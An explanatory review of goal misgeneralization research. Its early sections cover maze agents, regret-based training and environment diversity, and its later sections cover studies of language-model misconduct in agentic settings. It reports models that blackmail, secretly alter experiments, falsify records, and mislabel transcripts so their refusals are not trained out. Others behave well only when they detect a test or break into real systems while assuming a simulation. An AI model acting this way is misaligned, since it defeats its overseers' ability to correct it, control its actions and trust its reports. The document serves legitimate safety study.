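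Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which training raises the value v of the current goal until v = 1/τ, where τ is a constant fitted to the data. At that point the agent pursues the goal well enough, and learning stops. The second stage of training doesn't lower the value of an old feature unless that feature interferes. If the new object shares a feature with the old one, v starts closer to its final level, so the agent learns less about the new object's other features. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking, in which an established signal for food prevents an animal from learning about a second signal presented with the first.

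Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect overall. They trained each agent with only one random seed, so the preferences of any single agent are uncertain, but the patterns across all 108 agents are more reliable. All the agents were small networks in simple mazes, with at most two stages of training.

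## What kind of variety in training teaches the intended goal?

In Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment, the walls changed from maze to maze, which trained the mouse to find a route. The cheese was always in the same corner, so varying the walls did not distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner.

New layouts, obstacles and interfaces mostly add variety that exercises skills. Alice's assistant could practise on the booking systems of a thousand cities, and every booking would still fit both the intended goal and the restaurant proxy. A week when Alice has a cold and wants to talk by video would do more to separate the two goals. But one week is a tiny part of a long training run, and the assistant may lose so little reward by getting it wrong that training never corrects the mistake.

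### Distinguishing levels and regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues made this difference precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each maze or other starting setup a *level*, θ. The *return* V(π; θ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in that level under the intended goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible return there:

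G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly never loses reward in such a level, no matter how long it trains there. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a regret of more than C on the intended goal. Moving the cheese away from the corner usually makes a maze distinguishing, but it may not if the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, because a mouse heading for the corner will then collect it anyway.

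### An average can hide a wrong goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to maximize average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops slightly short of the maximum. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other 99% of levels. If it loses 0.8 in each distinguishing level, its average loss is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which is within the 0.02 margin, so training may stop at this policy. If 90% of the levels after release are distinguishing, its average loss there is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

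Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere passes. In the example, raising the share to 5% would rule that policy out, because its average loss would rise to 0.04. But a policy that went for the cheese in half of the distinguishing levels and the corner in the other half would still pass with a loss of 0.02, and its loss would rise to 0.36 after release.

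The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst level. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

min_π max_θ G(π; θ).

It works like a game against an opponent who studies the policy and picks the level where it falls furthest short. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent moves the cheese away from the corner. The proxy policy in the example has a worst-case regret of 0.8. The smallest possible worst-case regret is 0, because an agent that can see the whole level can in principle do the best thing in each one. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum loses at most 0.02 in any level, and so no more than that on average after release, whatever the mix of levels.

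The result about averages shows that training could produce a policy with the wrong goal, and whether it does depends on the network's inductive biases. The result about regret is stronger because it covers every policy that meets the standard, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one.

It matters that the opponent selects mazes for high regret rather than just low returns. An opponent selecting for low returns would choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, because no policy can score there. When the team tried this, about 80% of the opponent's collected mazes were unsolvable in most runs, and the agents didn't learn to perform well even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an opponent selecting for high regret would not choose it.

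The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. If two levels look identical but require different actions, no policy can be best in both. Some regret is then unavoidable, and training may leave a similar amount of avoidable regret in other levels. Alice's assistant is in this position if it can't tell whether she would rather meet in person and has no way to ask her.

### Testing the idea in grid worlds

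The team compared the two approaches in three small grid worlds modelled on the earlier Procgen experiments. They trained agents on mixtures of ordinary and distinguishing levels, then tested them on distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The last column of the table gives the approximate share that domain randomization, the standard random method, needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

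| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

With smaller shares, these agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they competently pursued the proxy.

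Two other methods approximated the opponent. *Prioritized level replay* draws levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores the highest-regret levels for more practice. *ACCEL* also creates similar levels by editing the stored ones, for example by adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The team tried a realistic estimate (the best return the agent had ever achieved in that level) and an exact calculation, which is feasible in a small maze but seldom elsewhere.

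In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Once such a level turned up, the agent had high regret on it, so ACCEL stored the level, made copies with small changes and returned to it often.

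Longer random training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, randomly trained agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of random training achieved less than most regret-based methods had in 200 million. But the regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step, because they also have to try out levels before choosing them.

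The regret-based methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. Prioritized level replay can only store levels it has drawn, so it could not store any distinguishing levels when their share was zero. A version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese anywhere succeeded even then. But the researchers wrote those edits knowing that the cheese's position was the feature that mattered, and developers of a real system may not know which feature to change.

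They also failed when the estimate of regret was poor. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the realistic estimate did worse than random training. The distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck. The best return on record was therefore too low, which made the agent's regret look smaller than it was. The problem would presumably be worse for an agent that negotiates rents, since nobody knows the lowest rent a landlord would have accepted.

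The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy depends on the setting. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failure, while Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent saw the maze as several layers, with the dish normally in six of them and the cheese in one. When the team showed the dish in only one layer, all the methods were fairly robust even with very small shares of distinguishing levels, so a proxy that is easier to see apparently takes more of these levels to correct.

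### When the situations are missing or the reward is wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on developers being able to train the agent in situations that distinguish the intended goal from others, and on the reward in those situations being correct.

If none of the available levels distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, the opponent cannot find one that does. A policy that pursues the proxy then has zero regret in every level, so it perfectly solves the training problem. Suppose the developers of Alice's assistant built their simulator before the pandemic and left out video calls. Searching that simulator more thoroughly would not help, because the guarantee covers only mixtures of the situations the simulator can produce.

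A wrong reward may do more damage in regret-based training than in random training, because the opponent seeks out situations where the intended behavior scores badly. If the grader gives full marks for any restaurant booking, even on days when Alice asked for a call, and none for setting up the call, then an assistant that does as she asked has high regret on those days. The opponent keeps producing such days until the assistant learns to book a table. With random training, the same mistake might have affected 1% of the assistant's practice and changed little. Regret-based training also makes rare situations common, and designers are less likely to have checked the scoring in those situations.

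### Which environments reveal a goal?

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour poses a similar problem. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an agent's behaviour may leave its reward function uncertain. The first is that reward functions may differ only in scale or by a constant, which is harmless. The second is that two different goals may happen to produce the same behaviour in one environment, in which case another environment can distinguish them.

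In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. This also gives some idea of how much it values each square.

An experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few to work out how much an agent values each square. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the agent first chooses between pairs of squares in a knockout tournament, with many pairs in each environment, until only its favourite is left. A similar tournament finds its least favourite. For each remaining square, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst square. The experimenter adjusts the odds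 to find the point where the agent switches, which gives the square's value. With *d* squares and a tolerated error of ε, the number of environments grows as log(*d*/ε). For 100 squares and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 for the worst square to 1 for the best, about 21 environments are enough.

Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares in which they could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With the best single maze they tried, the largest error in the estimated values was more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.97 with the better of two random methods and 0.27 with an algorithm that chose each maze to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, probably because additional random mazes no longer provided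 new information.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two environments can be enough to identify an agent's reward function if its choices are partly random. The paper assumes that the agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, so an observer can infer how strong its preferences are from how often it takes each action. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities of the four actions in each state add up to 1, so they provide only 300 independent facts and leave 100 numbers undetermined. From this environment alone, the observer can't tell whether the agent likes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. If the same actions lead to sufficiently different places in a second environment, the observer can separate the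 two and determine the reward function except for a constant.

Later work also considers how the observer will use the inferred reward function. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to resolve ambiguity about the reward function and aims to generalize to new tasks. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when observing several agents determines the reward function. It also describes cases where the observations are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward function remains uncertain.

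These results matter for training because a reward can favour one of two goals in an environment where they lead to different behaviour. They are less useful for discovering the goals of trained networks, because they assume the agent acts optimally or nearly optimally for a single fixed reward function. An optimal agent with a fixed reward for each square of a maze would respond only to the number of steps to the cheese, but the network that Mini and colleagues studied also responded to straight-line distance. Also, some goals, such as earning a high score, would fit every training environment.

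Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent without fully identifying its goal. Assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour, they derive theoretical bounds on what the agent may do in an unseen environment, which limit what an observer can predict from behaviour alone.

### How many environments rule out misleading features?

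Image classifiers can also learn a proxy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it learns to recognise the background and fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows are on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass varies between countries, but the link between cows and their shape doesn't. Standard training pools the pictures and discards this information.

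*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) keeps the environments separate and looks for features that allow one decision rule to be the best in all of them. In an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, a system has to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The digit's colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A system that just minimises its training errors will rely on colour, because shape matches the label only 75% of the time, and it will then fail the test.

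Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the stable features in linear problems, where predictions are weighted sums of the inputs, if it has enough environments and they differ sufficiently. The number required grows in proportion to the size of the problem. They considered this estimate pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that the pessimism was justified in a simple linear model. IRM succeeds there if and only if the environments outnumber the misleading features, so 1,000 such features require at least 1,001 environments. For non-linear problems, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's criterion and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one in training, but is wrong nearly every time when the misleading correlations are reversed.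 IRM avoids this failure only if the training environments roughly cover those the predictor is later used in, and in that case it has little advantage over ordinary training.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents a different method for reducing the number of environments needed. The algorithm divides the environments into small groups. It uses the first group to discard combinations of features whose statistics differ between environments, then repeats the test on the remaining combinations with each later group. A misleading combination may look stable in one group by chance, but it is unlikely to look stable in several. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features, so squaring the number of misleading features roughly doubles the environments needed.

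This saving depends on the assumption that, for each label, the useful features have the same statistics in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned against methods that match feature statistics, because even a genuine cause can vary between environments. Cows, for example, may look different in different countries. Both critical papers also assume unlimited data from each environment. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which IRM and related methods did not consistently outperform ordinary training.

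None of this work concerns agents, but it is a reason not to judge a training programme by its number of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of the same dataset don't count as diverse environments. Likewise, if a thousand coding environments all reward an agent for passing automatic tests, and passing them always coincides with fixing the bug, then training on all of them separates those two goals no better than training on one.

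### Broadening the training of language models

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes adding high-stakes decisions to the training of language models. The author, who spent about two decades in a lab that built neural network models of the brain, doubts that training a model to be helpful and harmless in small tasks will prepare it for such decisions. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence people to run the world in ways that almost everyone would prefer.

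The post distinguishes between relevant and irrelevant variety, with the example of a network learning to recognise forks. If the network has seen only forks with three to five tines, it may fail on one with two or six, so developers should vary the number of tines. They should also vary irrelevant features, such as the pattern on the handle, so that the network learns to ignore them. For a language model, relevant variety means different kinds of decisions, and irrelevant variety means scenarios that differ in details and length.

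High-stakes decisions may be situations where the intended goal leads to different behavior than other goals do. A model committed to staying under human control and one that does whatever its user argues for may behave identically when fixing bugs, but not when a user asks them to escape. The author expects developers to add only a small proportion of such scenarios because training is expensive. The grid-world experiments suggest that this may not be enough unless the training procedure concentrates on the scenarios where the model does badly.

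The author also warns that the training could backfire if it amounts to lying to an intelligent system about its goals. If developers trained a model to seek power ruthlessly and then trained it to conclude that it was a helpful assistant, the model might, if it reasoned well, decide that it had been mistaken about itself. The post includes no experiments of its own, and the author notes that little research has tested the idea directly.

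One reader replied that Anthropic seemed to have tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became more aware of being tested. The author called this bad news and suggested that the scenarios may have been too few and too alike, so the model learned to recognise them as tests. The author thought more varied contexts might help but wasn't sure how much. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it has learned another proxy from the added scenarios rather than the intended goal.

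Another reader asked why developers who could generate good examples of ethical decisions wouldn't use the same process to make the model's decisions. The author answered that training is more efficient, and that a capable model might ignore instructions given only in a prompt. A third reader doubted that anyone knows which kinds of variety are relevant for a language model. Its inputs can differ in so many ways that covering even a slightly wider range might take vastly more data.

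The author conceded that nobody knows, and gave an example of how training could go wrong. A network may have learned to represent both honesty in general and honesty only when someone can tell. Training for honesty could mainly strengthen the second, because graders can reward honesty only when they can tell whether the model is being honest. To separate the two, developers would need situations in which the grader can tell whether the model is being honest but the model believes nobody can.

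## Does good conduct trained in conversation carry over to agents with tools?

Developers have mostly taught language models good conduct in conversation. A model learns, for example, to refuse when a user asks for a stranger's medical records. That refusal fits two rules, "don't help people get private records" and "answer such requests with a refusal", which both lead to the same reply in a chat. In an *agentic setting*, where the model takes a series of actions with tools, a model that follows only the second rule could write a polite refusal and fetch the records anyway.

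### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Even leading models can refuse a request in writing and still make a forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six such models simulated tools for jobs in fields such as finance and law, then tried to get them to take forbidden actions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but made a forbidden tool call in 211 of those runs.

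With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs, which accounts for most of its lead. When a model used at least one tool, it avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. These figures may overstate the problem. In most of the six fields, the test counted any use of a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden, so a model that looked at the data and then refused to hand it over would fail.

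In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested five open-weight models on harmful chat requests, each paired with a version for a model with tools. Between 10% and 52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the tool version. The tool version was also worded differently, since it named the tools to use, but *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports violations even with identical prompts. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

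These studies tested finished models, whose earlier training may have included tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) instead fine-tuned seven small models to refuse, using examples without tool calls: 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. It then measured how often each model fetched a web page to help with other harmful requests. In three models the rate fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and these models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four gave no clear result. For harmless requests, one became less willing to use the tool and two stopped using it, while the fourth model produced garbled calls. The study trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. Refusals taught only in chat can evidently carry over to tools, but not reliably.

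In all of these tests, a user asks for something harmful. An agent can also choose a harmful action that nobody requested, and teaching it to refuse harmful requests may do little to prevent that.

### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of this second kind of misconduct, which it called *agentic misalignment*. In the best-known test, a model working for a fictional company reads emails revealing that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, an account of the company's response, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

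*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of misbehaviour in agentic settings. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have encouraged it. Or the safety training might have had gaps. It consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in an agentic setting the model might have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

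The team concluded that the misconduct came largely from gaps in what the safety training covered. Better safety examples reduced misconduct, and so did stories that changed the model's predictions about how AI characters behave, even when the rest of the training stayed the same. Misconduct also fell during RL, which would be surprising if the RL was rewarding it. In a scaled-down version of the original safety training, misconduct fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, apparently because the safety training had tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude.

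This evidence makes gaps a plausible cause, but it doesn't rule out a side effect of training for skills. The RL runs the team examined most closely used environments designed to teach harmlessness, so those runs couldn't show the effect of coding environments. A remedy can also work without addressing the original cause.

### Training on near-copies of the test

The team first had Claude generate dilemmas structured like the test, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. Averaged across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

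The researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the transcripts, such as to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. These transcripts more often gave ethical reasons for resisting, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%. Misconduct fell to about 1% with about 85 million tokens of such transcripts (a token is a word or part of a word).

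Both sets of transcripts showed a model resisting temptation, so that behaviour alone can't explain the difference. The explanations may account for it, as in Judd's dart experiment. But the extra instructions may have changed the model's actions as well as its reasons. In one of the better transcripts, for example, the model also plans to document the problem and object through proper channels.

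Even when this training reduced misconduct on the test, it did not reduce misconduct on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign but leaves most of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

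Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour also seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

The published dilemmas may no longer reveal much about current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that all four models tested refused unconditionally in 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and a similar one about corporate espionage. The paper attributes this to how long the scenarios have been public and calls for harder, less familiar ones.

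### Learning from other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient training set, the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the model for advice. In one example, a security specialist at a power company wants to let automatic defences shut down more of the grid without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The model explains the trade-offs and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and reversible. It leaves the people responsible to set the limit.

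Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies did. The model trained on the advice also did better on the broader assessment than the models trained on near-copies.

Switching from action to advice was not enough by itself. In the last step of producing the examples, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote each answer to follow Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should think and behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. Without an earlier step that made the users' questions more realistic, the rate was 2%. The quality of the answers evidently mattered most, though the rewriting may have improved both the advice and the reasons for it.

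The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of them resembled the test. The starting rate is higher than in the other experiments because these models had received much less safety training and the figure covers only blackmail.

Later training could undo such gains. Kutasov and colleagues prepared a smaller Claude model in several ways, then trained each version with RL. The versions that behaved better before RL still behaved better after it. This was a mild test, since the RL itself taught harmlessness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a harder test, in which agents trained for safety kept 84% of their safety gains after being trained for helpfulness.

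Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tried a similar method on small open models. They generated about 18,000 advice transcripts and stories from Claude's constitution, and a second set from a handbook on careful work that didn't cover values. They trained small model add-ons on each set. In a simulated office, models with the constitution add-ons almost stopped leaking embarrassing information. The handbook add-ons made models easier to talk into harmful answers, so the constitution's content mattered, not just the format of the examples. But the models that leaked less also refused more harmless requests and got worse at coding and using tools. Lowet was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so this was not a fully independent replication.

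### Adding tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether more varied RL environments would help. Their original safety environments covered many topics, but most contained just a harmful user request, sometimes with a short *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The team added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of these environments but left the user requests unchanged. The tools didn't help with answering the requests, so the model was still only having a conversation. Even so, the model improved faster on the agentic tests when the training mixture included the modified environments.

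The report's introduction describes the reduction in misconduct as substantial, but its results section describes a small, statistically significant increase in the rate of improvement. Faster improvement doesn't show that the model would behave better at the end of a longer run. The researchers also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed. Some of the new prompts described circumstances that seemed to justify the harmful request, which may have taught the model to resist more persuasive pressure.

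The result is still useful to developers because the change was so simple. Whether a model has tools should not affect how it answers a harmful request, but the model has no opportunity to learn this if tools never appear in its safety training. Developers are rapidly adding environments for coding and other skills, so safety training that stays the same covers a shrinking share of the situations in which a model works. Kutasov and colleagues warn developers not to assume that this training will generalize as well as it used to.

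### New dilemmas in the summer of 2026

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for other kinds of misconduct in newly written simulations. When they found a revealing scenario, they usually ran it 20 times with each model.

In one scenario, managers at an AI laboratory have overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models tested did so secretly, but all of them sometimes interfered without permission and told their colleagues, from 2 of 20 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6. In another scenario, a company founder wants help hiding a payment to himself. Claude models falsified or removed records in 0 to 8 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20.

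A third scenario exposed a weakness mainly in Claude models. The researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for instance because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that developers would instead discourage whatever was labeled "compliant", it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11.1% of the time under the first prompt.

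Stricter definitions of the labels and an option to decline each greatly reduced these errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the wrong label in 26.7% of cases when it could decline.

Claude Opus 4.5 went further in a fictional case where managers were about to publish misleading safety results. After they dismissed its concerns and the system blocked its attempt to contact outsiders, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and drafted a message for her to post outside the company.

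A lack of tools in safety training can't explain the labelling errors, because the models produced each label in a single reply without tools. The Claude models had ethical objections to surveillance and to mistreatment of AI systems, but acted on them by misleading the people they worked for. Under Claude's constitution, it should raise concerns or decline in such cases. Strengthening a model's moral concerns without teaching it how to act on them might make these failures more likely, but the study doesn't test this.

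The researchers searched for failures and adjusted some scenarios to particular models, so readers can't use the rates to rank models or estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use. They also chose transcripts for the labelling task about issues that Claude models tend to care about. Other models might mislabel transcripts about other issues.

### When a test reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to break into practice targets. They were also told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models kept trying to complete the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. The company had switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard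 in such tests.

After the first three incidents became known, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

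Anthropic released two of the models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, after adopting the methods described in *Teaching Claude Why*. It found two faults in the models' conduct. One was *recklessness*, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. The other was *biased reasoning*, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that let the model continue.

Mythos 5 had the most serious case of biased reasoning. It kept concluding in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When the researchers showed the same evidence one piece at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise it as a sign of a real system. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger clues that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried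 on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's audits before release had found milder forms of both faults but had not revealed that misconduct could be this severe. The auditors had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. In a later simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do in a real system.

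Anthropic suspects that newer training environments made these models less prone to biased reasoning. Some of these environments make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason, then reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This distinguishes a model that respects limits from one that tries to finish by any means. Anthropic had early versions of such environments when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the released version's training because it doubted their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

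To test the hypothesis, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through its RL and trained it further with more of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same copy, scored 4.1. This supports the hypothesis, but the released model's training had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. That penalty might have discouraged it from checking whether it had permission, so the environments may not explain the whole difference.

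Anthropic also suggests that training may make models too ready to believe they are in a simulation, since many of their training environments are simulated. If so, adding more simulated environments could make models more capable without correcting this belief, like adding more CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. This became less common as training went on, so the training did not obviously reward it. Anthropic has not found a single root cause and has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access for an independent investigation.

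### What changed between training and test

In Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy, the advice examples differed from the blackmail test a great deal in context but much less in the principles the model had to apply. To generate the examples, Kutasov and colleagues started from a description of the misconduct that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked Claude to list relevant principles from the constitution. In the incidents, the kind of task also changed, as did how easily a model could notice the ethical problem.

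| | Advice training | Blackmail test | 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to choose | The user | The model | The model |
| How the model acts | It writes an answer | It reads and sends emails | It works on computer systems for 10 to 34 hours |
| What the task is | To give advice | To handle a company's email | To break into a practice target |
| How clear the ethical problem is | The user describes the situation | The threat and the temptation are in the emails | The model has to work out that a target is real and off limits |

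The last row may explain much of Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs. But when researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model said every time that the permission did not cover them.

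Opus 4.7 could apply the rule about permission but seldom noticed that it was relevant, much as many people need a hint to solve the radiation problem. Reminders therefore worked well. In the replays, the model acted against the real system about 69% of the time. A notice on that system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

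This explanation doesn't fit Mythos 5 as well. Clearer signs that the situation was real made it acknowledge the possible harm, but it usually continued anyway. Training a model to notice ethical problems would probably have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5, which also needed to give the harm more weight than finishing its task.

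## How far do deliberately trained values spread across domains?

Anthropic's advice examples and its blackmail test both dealt with ethical dilemmas at work. Other researchers have tested models on topics less related to their training. One team trained models on cheese preferences and then asked them about politics. Another rewarded good conduct in conversations about health and checked whether the model cheated less at programming.

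### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Suppose a model learns from example chats to prefer cream cheese to Brie. The chats are consistent with a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or just a taste in cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which of these a model would learn by first training it on texts that explained the preference. They wrote two *model specs*, documents that describe how a model should behave. One attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to attachment to America. They generated a varied set of texts discussing each spec and trained one copy of a small Llama model on each set. Researchers call this stage *midtraining* because it comes between the original training on text and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese.

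The first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the chats about cheese showed these values less strongly.

In CoinRun, researchers corrected the proxy goal by moving the coin in some training levels, so that pursuing the proxy no longer always led to the coin. The cheese chats contained no situations that distinguished the two values, yet the models still learned one rather than the other. If this works in general, developers could use text to teach the intended goal where they can't build an environment that distinguishes it from a proxy.

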